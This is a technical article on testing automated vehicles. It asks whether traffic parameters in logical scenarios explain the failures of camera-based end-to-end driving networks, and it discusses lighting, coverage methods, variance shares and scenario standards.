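# Whether logical-scenario parameters capture what end-to-end driving networks respond to

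## What logical scenarios describe and what end-to-end networks receive

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which sensors and software do some or all of the driving. Engineers test such vehicles mostly in simulation, but also on proving grounds and public roads, and they often organise the tests by traffic situation, such as a car cutting in ahead or a queue braking. A *logical scenario* describes one type of situation by a set of parameters, each with a range of values, such as the speeds of the vehicles and the gap between them. An *end-to-end driving network* is a neural network, trained as a whole, that turns camera or other sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Its main input is usually a stream of images rather than speeds and gaps, and an image changes with the height of the sun and the paint on the car ahead as well as the distance to that car.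 Tests built on the parameters may therefore miss, misdescribe or miscount the network's failures.

### Three levels of scenario

The usual vocabulary comes from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018), which distinguishes three levels of description because different stages of a project require scenarios in different forms. Experts who analyse hazards at the start describe scenarios in words, engineers who write technical requirements need ranges of physical quantities, and a simulator needs exact numbers.

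A *functional scenario* describes the situation in words from an agreed vocabulary. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. It may also specify a probability distribution for a range, or a condition that links two parameters. A *concrete scenario* fixes one value for every parameter, and only concrete scenarios can be run.

Their own example is a car following a truck through a curve, and a motorway cut-in goes through the same steps. The functional scenario is the sentence "a car in the next lane moves over, close in front of the automated vehicle". To make it a logical scenario, an engineer has to choose quantities to represent "moves over" and "close". UNECE, the United Nations body behind many vehicle regulations, gives one set of quantities in Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. The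 guidance annex describes a cut-in by road geometry and the behaviour of other vehicles, with symbols for quantities that include the starting speeds, the gap along the road and the other car's sideways speed. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, used a version with three velocities and varied the gap separately as a *headway*, the time the following vehicle needs to cover the gap at its current speed.

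| Quantity | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated vehicle | 20 to 60 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 10 to 50 km/h, and below that of the automated vehicle | 40 km/h |
| Gap, as headway | 0.2 to 2.0 s | 1.0 s (about 17 m) |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.5 to 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |

The ranges are illustrative. The headways come from de Gelder and Op den Camp, and the first row covers the speeds for which the UN annex contains simulated results. The values in the other two rows are only plausible. In the concrete scenario, the automated vehicle closes on the other car at 20 km/h and hits it after 3.0 seconds unless it brakes or steers away. The other car needs 3.5 seconds to cross a 3.5-metre-wide lane, so the collision happens before it finishes changing lanes. Adding a pass criterion, such as "no collision", turns the concrete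 scenario into a test case.

The condition in the second row comes from the scenario's verbal description. *From Functional to Logical Scenarios* (Menzel, Bagschik and colleagues, 2019) points out that a vehicle can only approach another if it is the faster of the two, so randomly chosen values must meet that condition. Engineers can also start from recordings. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) took 136 cut-ins from drone footage of German motorways and turned them into concrete scenarios for simulation. Eight of them began with a gap of under 5 metres. In these parameterised copies, the sideways positions of the simulated cars differed from those of the real ones by 0.40 metres on average.

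The definition allows a logical scenario to cover more than traffic. The UN annex says that testers could add lighting conditions or road friction, and the 2019 paper sorts scenario elements into five layers, the last for the environment (later versions have six). But the core list for a cut-in is usually short and geometric. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) reproduces a list with six entries: two speeds, three distances and an offset within the lane. *Traffic parameters* are speeds, gaps, positions, road geometry and types of road user. An *unlisted factor* is anything that can change a network's behaviour but is not a parameter of the scenario in use. Sunlight is an unlisted factor for the table above, but would stop being one if the tester added the height of the sun as a fifth row.

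### Why testers sample parameters

The alternative to scenario-based testing is test driving. Wachenfeld and Winner, cited by Menzel and colleagues, calculated that it would take 6.62 billion test kilometres to have a 50% chance of showing that a highly automated vehicle is twice as good as a human driver. A hundred cars driving at 60 km/h day and night would need about 126 years to cover that distance. Wachenfeld and Winner called this the "approval trap", and Steimle, Menzel and Maurer (2021) repeat the phrase when they argue for scenarios in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches*.

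A logical scenario lets the tester target the situations that matter and count them. If the tester varies the speeds in the cut-in by steps of 10 km/h, the headway by 0.2 seconds and the sideways speed by 0.5 m/s, there are 15 permitted pairs of speeds, ten headways and three sideways speeds. That makes 450 concrete scenarios, and a simulator can run them all. If the tester also knows how often each combination occurs on real roads, they can use the results to estimate risk. Parameters also allow *importance sampling*, which runs more of the scenarios where the vehicle is likely to get into trouble and then corrects the estimate for this oversampling.

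However, each added parameter multiplies the number of runs. A fifth parameter with five values raises it from 450 to 2,250, and another five-value parameter raises it to 11,250. De Gelder and Op den Camp add that having more parameters makes estimates of how often their combinations occur less accurate. Testers therefore have good reasons to keep the list short, but each quantity they leave out becomes an unlisted factor.

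De Gelder and Op den Camp measured how much omitting a parameter can matter, using simulations without cameras. They took 362 recorded cut-ins, ran each at ten headways, and tested four driver models in the following car. These models are simple formulas that decide from positions and speeds when to brake. They ran each simulation with the recorded motion of the car cutting in, and again with a simplified motion built from a few parameters, then checked whether the same runs failed. Including that car's acceleration as a parameter alongside the three velocities improved the agreement. Leaving out its sideways speed, so that it moved into the lane instantly, made the agreement much worse in most cases, because the following car had less time to react and failed in runs it had passed with the recorded motion. Which set of parameters worked best depended on the driver model and the criterion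 for failure.

That result has limited relevance to camera-based networks. Acceleration and sideways speed are traffic parameters, and an engineer can add them if they are missing. A driver model can respond only to traffic parameters because it receives no other input.

### A list of objects or an image

A conventional automated vehicle has a *modular stack*, in which separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control each pass their results to the next. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that object detection in such a stack typically outputs a bounding box and a class label, and drops the rest of the scene. The planner then works with something like "car, 17 metres ahead, 40 km/h, drifting left". A logical scenario uses nearly the same terms, so a tester can feed the numbers in the table straight to the planner without omitting anything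 it would normally receive.

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the first paper on the simulator of that name, compared a modular stack with an end-to-end network. The modular stack began with a network that sorted every pixel of the camera image into one of five categories: road, sidewalk, lane marking, dynamic object and miscellaneous static object. A rule-based planner then chose among five states, one of them "hazard-stop", and a controller turned its waypoints into steering, throttle and brake. Light and paint could affect the planner only by changing how the perception programs labelled the image. The end-to-end network received the image from a forward-facing camera and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and output steering, throttle and brake directly.

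A modular vehicle can still crash because of glare. If low sun hides a car from the detector, the planner gets a list without that car. But engineers can trace the error to the missing object in the list, and they can test the detector on images and the planner on scenarios. An end-to-end network may have no such intermediate output to inspect.

How an end-to-end network represents a scene depends on its design. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that the term "end-to-end" now covers much more than networks that turn camera images into steering commands. Inputs may include lidar (laser ranging), maps, the vehicle's own speed and a route, and the output is now usually a path for the next few seconds, which a separate controller follows. Many networks also build an internal map of the scene seen from above, or a set of tokens that stand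 for individual objects. They count as end-to-end because training optimises all of these parts for the final plan. A network that reduces the scene to object tokens describes it in terms closer to those of a logical scenario than one that steers from pixels, though Guan and colleagues warn that such tokens may miss road texture, small obstacles and other context. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a newer family, *vision-language-action models*, which combine perception with reasoning in natural language to produce driving actions.

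### Training by imitation

Most end-to-end networks learn by imitation. A human or an expert program drives, and a recorder stores what the camera showed, *o*, what command the driver was following, *c*, and what the driver did, *a*. Training then adjusts the weights *θ* of the network *F* to make the total error over all recorded moments as small as possible:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ ℓ( F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

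where ℓ measures how far the network's action is from the driver's. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used about 14 hours of such driving. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), which introduced the version with commands, describes the recording in more detail. A person sat at a steering wheel and pedals in front of a simulated view of 800 by 600 pixels, stayed below 60 km/h, tried not to hit anything, and ignored traffic lights and stop signs. A network trained on those recordings has no reason to stop at a red light.

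The formula contains no term for the gap or for the speed of the other car. The network can lower its error by using any pattern in the images that helps predict the driver's action. The gap is one such pattern. Another may be a *context cue*, an object that happened to accompany a manoeuvre in the training data, such as a warning sign that stood before most of the lane changes. Guan and colleagues describe a related shortcut, in which a network relies on the car's own speed and route and makes too little use of the camera. The training objective allows such shortcuts but does not make them inevitable, and only an experiment can show whether a given network has learned one.

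Imitation has a second weakness, which is that the recordings show the road as a competent driver sees it. Once the network drifts a little towards the kerb, it receives images that are rare in its training data, responds less well to them, and drifts further. Dosovitskiy and colleagues injected noise while the human drove, to make the network more robust. The drift matters for testing because a factor the scenario does not list, such as low sun, can cause a slight steering error that takes the vehicle into positions its training data did not cover.

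### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and CARLA

In an *open-loop test*, the network receives recorded sensor data and the tester scores its output against what the human driver did, often as the average distance in metres between the two paths. The output doesn't affect what the network receives next. If the network would have braked too late for the cut-in, the next frame still shows the road from where the human driver was, safely further back. In a *closed-loop test*, the network's actions move the vehicle and so change what its sensors record next. A small error can then grow into a crash, or the network can recover from it, neither of which can happen in an open-loop test.

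Guan and colleagues explain that open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same networks differently because open-loop scoring penalizes a safe path that differs from the human's and can reward a network that mostly extrapolates its own speed. Open-loop tests have the advantage of using real camera images, whereas most closed-loop tests use rendered ones. Some intermediate benchmarks simulate driving a planned path through a real recording in which the other vehicles do not react.

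Much of the closed-loop work uses CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a game engine. A server moves the vehicles and renders the scene, while the driving system under test runs as a separate program that receives sensor readings and sends back steering, throttle and brake commands. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes CARLA as a standard platform for developing and benchmarking driving algorithms. CARLA also provides the exact position and bounding box of every moving object, so researchers can run a *privileged planner*, which receives the true positions and no images, through the same scenario as a camera-based network. If the planner completes the scenario safely and the network crashes, the traffic alone did not make the crash unavoidable.

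A concrete scenario also leaves much of the simulated scene unspecified. Four numbers are enough to place the two cars in the cut-in and set them moving, but to render an image, CARLA also needs a sun, a sky, a road surface and a colour for the other car. The 2017 version offered two lighting conditions and nine kinds of weather, 18 combinations in all, and chose vehicle colours at random. The 450 cut-ins therefore correspond to 8,100 combinations of traffic, lighting and weather, not counting differences in paint, buildings or sensor faults. The 18 versions of each cut-in are the same test for a planner that works from object positions, unless rain changes the grip of the tyres, but an end-to-end network receives 18 different inputs, and the tester has to find out whether the differences affect its driving.

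### Finding, explaining and counting failures

Three questions follow, and their answers can differ for the same network. Do tests over the parameters *find* its failures? Do the parameters *explain* the failures, so that someone who knows the speeds and gaps can tell which runs will fail? Do the tests give the same failure *rate* that the vehicle would show on the road? A developer who wants to repair the network needs an explanation, while an authority deciding whether to approve the vehicle may need only a correct rate.

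Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) observe in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* that a search over a logical scenario can find only dangers that its parameters actively influence and that the simulator computes accurately. They also note that testers explaining results often assume *smoothness*, meaning that a slightly smaller gap, for example, should give a slightly worse result, so testers can learn from one run about similar ones. They doubt that this holds where machine learning processes the sensor data, because small changes in the input can make such a system misclassify it.

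For the rate, they write the quantity that a tester wants as a probability. In slightly simplified form it is

p = P( κ(S(C)) ≥ c )

Here *C* is a concrete scenario drawn at random from a logical scenario, *S* is the simulation, κ scores the run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (critical), and *c* is the threshold for failure. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the distribution of *C* and the simulator are. For an end-to-end network, *S* must also reproduce light, weather and textures in the proportions in which they occur on real roads.

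Testers can get different results for the same network depending on how they set the light. A hypothetical network might brake for every cut-in at midday and for none at sunset. A tester who leaves the simulator at midday runs all 450 concrete scenarios and finds no failure. A second tester draws evenly from CARLA's 18 combinations, nine of which have a sunset, and finds failures in about half the runs. The four parameters explain none of these failures, which are spread evenly over speeds and gaps. A cut-in with a headway of 2.0 seconds fails at sunset, while one with 1.0 second passes at noon. The second tester's failure rate is also wrong for real roads. If only one real cut-in in twenty happens in such light, the network fails in 5 per cent of them, a tenth of the rate found in the test. A third tester, who samples light in the proportions found on the road, gets the 5 per cent right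 but still cannot tell which cut-ins the vehicle will miss if light is not among the recorded parameters.

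## When a set of parameters can account for a network's failures

The hypothetical network that braked at midday and failed at sunset was an extreme case. Most networks probably fail occasionally in good light and more often in bad light. Some notation helps describe what we can learn by testing them.

Let *t* be the traffic parameters and *u* the unlisted factors under discussion, such as light or paint. The sensors receive *g(t, u)*, a stream of images that mixes the two. Let *p(t, u)* be the probability of failure, judged over the whole run in a closed-loop test.

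A sweep over the traffic parameters, such as the 450 cut-ins, holds *u* at a single value *u₀*, often whatever the simulator starts with. It therefore measures *p(t, u₀)*. On the road, vehicles meet the same cut-in under many skies, and the rate at which they fail in it is an average over *u*:

r(t) = E[ p(t, u) | t ]

The simplest way for *p(t, u₀)* to equal *r(t)* is for the network to ignore *u*. A planner that works from object positions does this unless the tyres' grip changes, and an end-to-end network may learn to do it if its training data contain the same manoeuvres in every kind of light. The notation alone therefore does not prove that sweeps fail for end-to-end networks, because *p* need not depend on *u* even though *g* always does.

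The two also agree if conditions on the road rarely differ from *u₀*, as for a shuttle that runs only around midday in dry weather. Its operator has narrowed the *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light in which a driving system is supposed to work. The two can also agree by chance, if the failure rate at *u₀* happens to equal the average rate. For example, a sweep in light rain could overstate the failures on dry days and understate those in storms by equal amounts. These errors would no longer cancel if the vehicle moved to a drier country.

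How much agreement a tester needs depends on the question. To count failures, it is enough if *p(t, u₀)* and *r(t)* have the same average over *t*. To find them, the sweep needs some chance of failure at *u₀* in every part of the range where the road produces failures, and it can do that while getting the rate badly wrong. To explain them, someone who knows *t* should be able to tell how likely a failure is. A natural measure of this is a share of variance:

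S = Var( E[p | t] ) / Var(p)

Var(p) is the variance of the failure probability over all the traffic and light that the vehicle meets. The numerator is the variance that remains after averaging over *u* for each *t*. The share is 1 if the speeds and gaps fully determine the failure probability, and 0 if every cut-in has the same average failure probability. Statisticians call this share the first-order Sobol index, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends variance-based analysis of this type for identifying the main failure modes in a simulation.

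### An invented example

Suppose a quarter of the cut-ins in a logical scenario are hard, with short gaps and large differences in speed, and the rest are easy. Low sun occurs in 5% of driving and is equally common in hard and easy cut-ins. These numbers are invented.

| Failure rate | Ordinary light (95% of driving) | Low sun (5%) | Average on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-ins (a quarter) | 4% | 20% | 4.8% |
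| Easy cut-ins (three quarters) | 0% | 12% | 0.6% |
| All cut-ins | 1.0% | 14% | 1.65% |

A sweep in ordinary light gives a failure rate of 1.0%, while the true rate is 1.65%. More runs in ordinary light do not reduce this error. After 10,000 of them, the 95% confidence interval would typically be about 0.8% to 1.2%, well below the true rate.

About 42% of the failures on the road occur in low sun. About 27% of all failures lie in the easy part of the range, where the sweep shows none, and smaller steps in speed or gap would not find them.

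The traffic parameters explain about 29% of the variance of *p*. The two row averages, 4.8% and 0.6%, have a variance of 3.3 squared percentage points when weighted by how common the rows are, while the four cell rates have a variance of 11.5. Light alone explains another 70%. The last 1% or so is interaction, since low sun adds 16 points to the failure rate of a hard cut-in but only 12 to that of an easy one. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026) defines a *total-effect index* for a model of vehicle radio, which also counts a factor's interactions. For the traffic parameters here, that index would be about 30%.

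The 29% is a share of variance, not of failures. Variance gives heavy weight to large departures from the mean, and the largest ones here occur in low sun. The hard quarter of the range still produces 73% of the failures, at eight times the rate of the rest, so a developer who knew only the traffic parameters would be right to look at short gaps first.

The share also depends on things unrelated to the network. If half the driving took place in low sun, as it would if conditions were drawn evenly from CARLA's 18 combinations of light and weather, traffic would explain only 14%. If low sun coincided with rush hour, and so accompanied 12.5% of the hard cut-ins and 2.5% of the easy ones, the figure would rise to 39%, because the gaps would partly predict the light. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) lists independent parameters among the conditions for using Sobol indices. The table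 also averages over paint, road surface and everything else except light. If a tester recorded enough of these to predict the outcome of every run, *p* would always be 0 or 1, its variance would be 14 times larger, and traffic would explain 2% of it. A figure for *S* means little unless the tester also states which factors *u* contains and how often each value occurs.

### Factors held fixed, named coarsely or not named

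The easiest omission to repair is a named factor that the tester holds fixed. *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) presents a framework for programming simulated driving tests. Its introductory example varies the light intensity from 0.2 to 1.0 and the number of lanes between two, four and six, but sets the fog to zero. Fog is already part of the simulated world, so making it a parameter needs only a small change to the code. Low sun in the invented example is a factor of this kind. The tester can rerun the cut-ins with the sun low, give those results a weight of 5%, and obtain the correct 1.65%.

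A single factor can also cover more than one condition. In one case study, Majumdar and colleagues gave light two values, "Noon" and "Evening". Noon was much brighter, and its light also came from the opposite direction, so a difference in results between the two could be due to either change. Suppose that in the invented example half of all low-sun driving is towards the sun and half away from it. The 12% failure rate in easy cut-ins could then be the average of 24% facing the sun and 0% with the sun behind. A tester who adds "low sun" to the list, but tests only with the sun behind the car, sees no failures in easy cut-ins and removes the factor. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) finds similar gaps in the usual ways of describing scenarios, which do not yet explicitly cover, for example, the surface materials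 that affect radar reflections.

A network's failures can also depend on factors that nobody has thought to name. The tester then has no value to change, and the simulator may be unable to render them. Neurohr and colleagues mention new kinds of vehicle, new traffic rules and changes in how people drive once automated vehicles are around. Training can add others, such as a context cue that happened to be in the recordings. Hoss and colleagues warn that weaknesses a network has learned may cause more critical behaviour than the external influences engineers usually suspect. If so, the right list of factors differs from one network to the next, and retraining can change it.

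### Covering many factors with few tests

A good reply to these examples is that any factor with a name can become a parameter. The definition of a logical scenario allows this, and standards and scenario catalogues contain long lists of candidates. Adding parameters fully handles the fixed factors, and using finer values handles many of the coarse ones. This approach works best for vehicles with a narrow task. Hoss and colleagues think engineers could work through the relevant influences by hand for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. They expect this to be harder for a vehicle that drives itself around a city.

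The drawback is the number of runs. Ten factors at five levels each make 9,765,625 combinations, and testing each one with all 450 cut-ins would take about 4.4 billion runs.

*Combinatorial testing* reduces the number by no longer requiring every combination of all the factors. The tester picks a small number *k* and requires only that, for any *k* of the factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one run. This is *k-wise coverage*. *WM-Cov* (2026) uses the pairwise version (*k* = 2) to score sets of simulated drives, on the grounds that driving failures often arise from interactions between context and behaviour. With three factors of two values each, there are eight combinations, and four runs cover all the pairs:

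| Run | Sun | Fog | Other car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | none | pale |
| 2 | high | dense | dark |
| 3 | low | none | dark |
| 4 | low | dense | pale |

The runs include low sun with and without fog, and with both dark and pale cars, but none combines low sun, dense fog and a dark car.

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. *Combinatorial Testing* (Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 2010) gives the case of 20 factors at five levels, which make about 95 trillion combinations, but as few as 45 runs cover all the pairs. Deleting ten of the columns leaves a suite for ten factors, so 45 runs are enough there too. Larger values of *k* require more runs. Covering every set of four factors takes at least 5⁴ = 625 runs, and every set of six at least 15,625.

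Testers can choose runs at random instead of constructing a special set. Majumdar and colleagues show that, for *N* factors with two values each, 2ᵏ(k log N − log δ) random runs cover every combination of values for any *k* factors with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For ten such factors, 93 random runs cover all combinations of three values with a probability of at least 99%.

All of this assumes that failures depend on only a few factors at once, and the evidence for that comes from conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared them with records for medical devices, a web browser and a web server. In the figures that Bryce and colleagues reproduce, single values triggered 68% of the NASA faults, single values and pairs together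 triggered 93%, and combinations of up to four values accounted for all of them. A few browser and server faults needed six. The American standards institute NIST reports that it has never seen a failure involving more than six factors.

This probably doesn't carry over to a driving network. Kuhn and colleagues equate such testing with exhaustive testing only where variables take a few discrete values and the software does not depend on complex sequences of events. Closed-loop driving meets neither condition. They add that nobody can know in advance how many factors a failure will require. Given only the listed factors, a network's failures are also probabilistic. A pairwise suite might contain a single easy cut-in in low sun, which would pass 88% of the time in the invented example. The tester would need 24 such runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

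*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from neural networks. It distorted the inputs of five networks, including an object detector for driving images and a traffic-sign classifier. The image distortions included blur and brightness, each at several strengths. If such effects acted independently, their success rates would multiply, so effects that leave 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy alone would leave about 50% together. Arif and colleagues instead trained a separate model on the results for one or two effects at a time. It predicted accuracy under three or four effects with an aggregate error below 7%. That is good support for the assumption when predicting average accuracy, but an error close to 7 percentage points would be several times larger than a failure rate of 1.65%.

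The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides conditions into factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for networks that answer questions about images. If a tester treats CARLA's 18 combinations of light and weather as one factor, pairwise coverage includes each combination with every car colour. Treating light and weather as separate factors can make the suite smaller, but it may then never include a dark car at sunset in the rain. *M³-Test* judges test suites by the failures they expose, because earlier work found that covering more of a network's neurons did not always improve defect detection.

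For continuous factors such as fog density there are infinitely many values, and Majumdar and colleagues use *dispersion* instead. They rescale every range to run from 0 to 1 and look for the largest empty box among the tests *A*:

dispersion(A) = the largest volume of a box B, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains no test in A

Random points form clumps and leave holes. A *Halton sequence* leaves smaller holes because it follows a fixed rule that keeps placing points in the gaps. Along the first axis, it usually runs ½, ¼, ¾, ⅛ and so on. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two methods on a camera-based network that had to stop for a pedestrian. They varied the pedestrian's speed from 2 to 10 metres per second and the car's distance when the pedestrian stepped out from 30 to 60 metres. A hundred random runs had a dispersion, a measure of the size of the holes, of 0.092 and produced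 7 failures. A hundred Halton runs had a dispersion of 0.041 and produced 10 failures. The smaller holes result from the sequence's rule, but the three extra failures could be chance.

With a dispersion of 0.041, any box-shaped region of failures that fills more than 4.1% of the space must contain a test. For two factors, this guarantee is useful, because a box that size is a square with sides of about a fifth of each range. For ten factors, its sides are 73% of each range, so the network could fail throughout a box spanning 70% of every factor's range without any test landing there. Limiting the sides of untested boxes to a fifth of each range would take on the order of ten million runs, about as many as the full grid.

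Conclusions about smaller regions depend on the smoothness assumption. Hoss and colleagues also doubt this assumption, because object-detection networks can respond in an extremely non-linear way to slight changes in the weather. Neither kind of coverage gives a failure rate directly, because the runs are spread over the ranges without regard to how often each condition occurs on the road.

### The open context

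Both methods cover a list that someone has already written. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, argue that nobody can show such a list to be complete. They call public roads an *open context*, an environment with infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, where new ones can appear after the vehicle goes on sale. Developers must replace it with a finite model and decide what to include. The right choice depends on the vehicle. For example, metal structures may matter to a radar, while heat radiation is irrelevant unless it can affect one of the sensors. Developers can't check their choice against a full description of the road because none exists.

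The most important step in the argument for logical scenarios is that developers usually derive the tests from the same model that guided the design, so a factor missing from the model is also missing from the tests, and the vehicle passes. Poddey and colleagues call this a *misleading argument* and consider it worse than having no evidence, because it seems to support a false assumption. A team that both trains and tests its network in a simulator set to midday is in this position. Adding detail to the same model cannot restore the missing factor, so the team has to return to the stage where the factor dropped out. Poddey and colleagues therefore want monitors that check the developers' assumptions before and after release, using methods that do not share the model's limits.

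Even if a road has infinitely many characteristics, a network may respond to only a few of them, so an incomplete list of parameters may still include everything that matters. The argument that a road has too many characteristics to list also applies to modular vehicles, whose cameras work on the same roads. It does rule out a proof that the list is complete, so the remaining failure rate has to be measured.

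Even a finite list of feature combinations is hard to observe in full. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) sorted simulated city driving by features of the road, traffic, weather and time of day. They recorded 100 five-minute runs in CARLA and treated each car in turn as the test vehicle, which gave them 113,767 stretches of driving. These included 26% of all the combinations, though some of the 3,702 that never occurred may be impossible. With only road and traffic features, 15 combinations made up three quarters of the driving.

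Sampling from real driving does not require a list of factors. A vehicle on public roads encounters *t* and *u* together in their real proportions, including factors that nobody has named. In 10,000 real cut-ins, the network in the invented example would fail about 165 times, and about 45 of those failures would be in easy cut-ins, whether or not anyone had considered the sun as a factor. The estimated failure rate would be correct to within sampling error.

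This works only if the engineers keep *u*. If they reduce the recordings to speeds and gaps and replay those in a simulator set to midday, they keep the sampled traffic but lose the recorded lighting. The sample must also represent the roads and seasons in which the vehicle will drive. Poddey and colleagues treat this as a precondition for any statistical argument, and note that a changing environment makes it hard to meet. Neurohr and colleagues likewise expect experts to justify their choice of recording locations.

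Rare factors are a harder problem. If an unnamed factor occurs in one cut-in in 100,000 and always causes a failure, testers need about 300,000 real cut-ins for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. Schallau and colleagues consider it infeasible to drive the billions of miles required for a purely statistical safety case for every new vehicle or software update, and a retrained network is a software update. When a failure does turn up in the sample, engineers have the images, but to work out whether the sun, the paint or the gap caused it, they need runs that change one of these and keep the others fixed.

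## Lighting, weather and sensor faults in standards and scenario catalogues

To rerun a cut-in with only the sun changed, engineers need a record of the sun's position, which a list of speeds and gaps doesn't include. Designers of scenario-based tests noticed this long ago, and their published schemes now include sunlight, fog, badly mounted sensors and hidden pedestrians. Critics who say such testing ignores these conditions therefore need to show what the schemes still leave out.

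### Six layers for describing a scene

The six-layer model comes from PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway driving. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended it to cities.

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | lanes, markings, signs, potholes, surface material |
| 2. Roadside structures | buildings, trees, guardrails, advertising boards |
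| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | roadwork signs, a fallen tree |
| 4. Dynamic objects | vehicles (also parked ones), pedestrians, animals |
| 5. Environmental conditions | sun, street lighting, rain, fog, wind, ice on the road |
| 6. Digital information | state of traffic lights, messages between vehicles |

Light and weather belong to Layer 5, but their effects can fall in other layers. Snow that covers a lane marking for the whole scenario counts as a temporary change to the road, in Layer 3. If falling snow gradually covers the marking, the marking belongs to Layer 4 because its state changes during the scenario.

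Scholtes and colleagues deliberately leave occlusion out of their layer model. Whether a van hides a pedestrian depends on the observer's position, and the model describes the scene independently of any observer. A tester who knows where everything stands can calculate what is visible to each camera. The model omits tyre friction for a similar reason, because it depends on the tyre as well as the road. By the same logic, a dead camera pixel belongs to no layer, because it is part of the vehicle under test, not its surroundings.

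Any object in the model can have a colour and a material. The paint on the car ahead fits in Layer 4, and a warning sign fits in Layer 1, or in Layer 3 if it stands at roadworks. Engineers can therefore already use the model to describe most of the unlisted factors discussed so far, but they still have to decide which ones to vary.

That decision often depends on which module of the driving stack is being tested. Scholtes and colleagues suggest that engineers can test a motion planner with the road, the signs and the moving objects, and need roadside structures and weather only for perception. Earlier work that they cite went further and defined logical scenarios for motorways from Layer 4 alone. An end-to-end network handles both perception and planning, so the planner's list is not enough to test it.

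Layer 5 is also hard to fill in from recordings. Scholtes and colleagues could tell from a drone video of a junction that the road was dry and that objects cast shadows, but they found a complete description difficult without extra data. Testers who take speeds and gaps from such a video have to determine the lighting another way, for instance by calculating the sun's height from the time and place.

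### From a physical cause to a test parameter

The six layers give engineers no reason to vary one entry rather than another. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026), now in Version 4.0, provides one by listing what can physically disturb each of the three jobs of a driving system. The association sees problems with two common alternatives, long-distance test driving and databases of recorded traffic. Test driving could miss a dangerous factor that happened not to occur, and public recordings consist mostly of images and trajectories and often lack the causes of perception errors.

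| Job | Output | Disturbance | Physical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | positions of the vehicle and of surrounding traffic | perception disturbance | visible light for cameras, radio waves for radar, infrared for lidar |
| Decision | path and target speed | traffic disturbance | road layout, positions and behaviour of other road users |
| Operation | commands to the actuators | vehicle-dynamics disturbance | road surface, tyres, slope, wind |

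Traffic disturbances are the familiar logical scenarios. Combining four road layouts with the actions of the automated vehicle and a surrounding vehicle gives 58 types. Perception disturbances include light, weather, blocked views and some problems with the vehicle itself, such as a badly mounted sensor, an uneven load that tilts the car, or a bicycle rack in front of a sensor.

To find perception disturbances, engineers use *principle models*, which derive the conditions that disturb a sensor from the way it works. The framework has five of these models for radar, three for lidar and three for cameras. The camera models cover occlusion, loss of contrast and overexposure. Engineers set the range for each condition from legal limits or statistics. For example, if the authorities close a road when visibility drops below 50 metres, engineers don't need to test thicker fog there.

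Low sun can overexpose a camera image. A camera pixel measures light only up to a maximum and records the same value for anything brighter. Suppose, for illustration, that its values run from 0 to 255 and reach 255 at a brightness of 1,000 units. In ordinary light, a pale car at 600 units and the road behind it at 750 come out as 153 and 191, so the edge of the car is visible. If low sun doubles both brightnesses and the exposure stays the same, both come out as 255 and the edge disappears. The likely error is a missed car. It depends on the sun's height, its direction relative to the road and the brightness of the surfaces, so these become parameters. Five heights and two directions would turn the 450 cut-ins into 4,500 runs, and records of the sun's height would supply the range of heights.

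Geometry determines what a vehicle occludes. For example, a car with a camera at its front drives at 50 km/h past a parked van, with 2 metres between the camera's path and the side of the van. A pedestrian walks towards the car's path at 1.5 metres per second, 1 metre beyond the van's far end. When the camera is 20 metres from that end, the line of sight past the van's corner meets her path 2.1 metres to the side of the camera. If she has just reached that point, she comes into view 21 metres ahead, and if the car doesn't brake, it hits her 1.5 seconds later. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and then brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop, which is more than the distance available. At 40 km/h, the same driver needs only about 17 metres.

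The distances and speeds in this example are all traffic parameters, so a logical scenario can include the occlusion without any new type of entry. But the pedestrian comes into view gradually. If her body is 0.3 metres deep, she takes 0.2 seconds to emerge, and the car covers 2.8 metres in that time. Geometry determines the share of her body that the camera can see at each moment, but how much must be visible before the network brakes depends on what it has learned.

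The pass criterion applies to the whole vehicle. Engineers add the perception disturbance to a traffic scenario and check whether the vehicle avoids collisions at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", a skilled driver who is always attentive. If the driver in the van example were the benchmark, the collision at 50 km/h would count as unpreventable, and the vehicle would only have to reduce the harm. This criterion suits end-to-end networks because a tester needs only the sensor input and the vehicle's resulting movement.

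### The international standard

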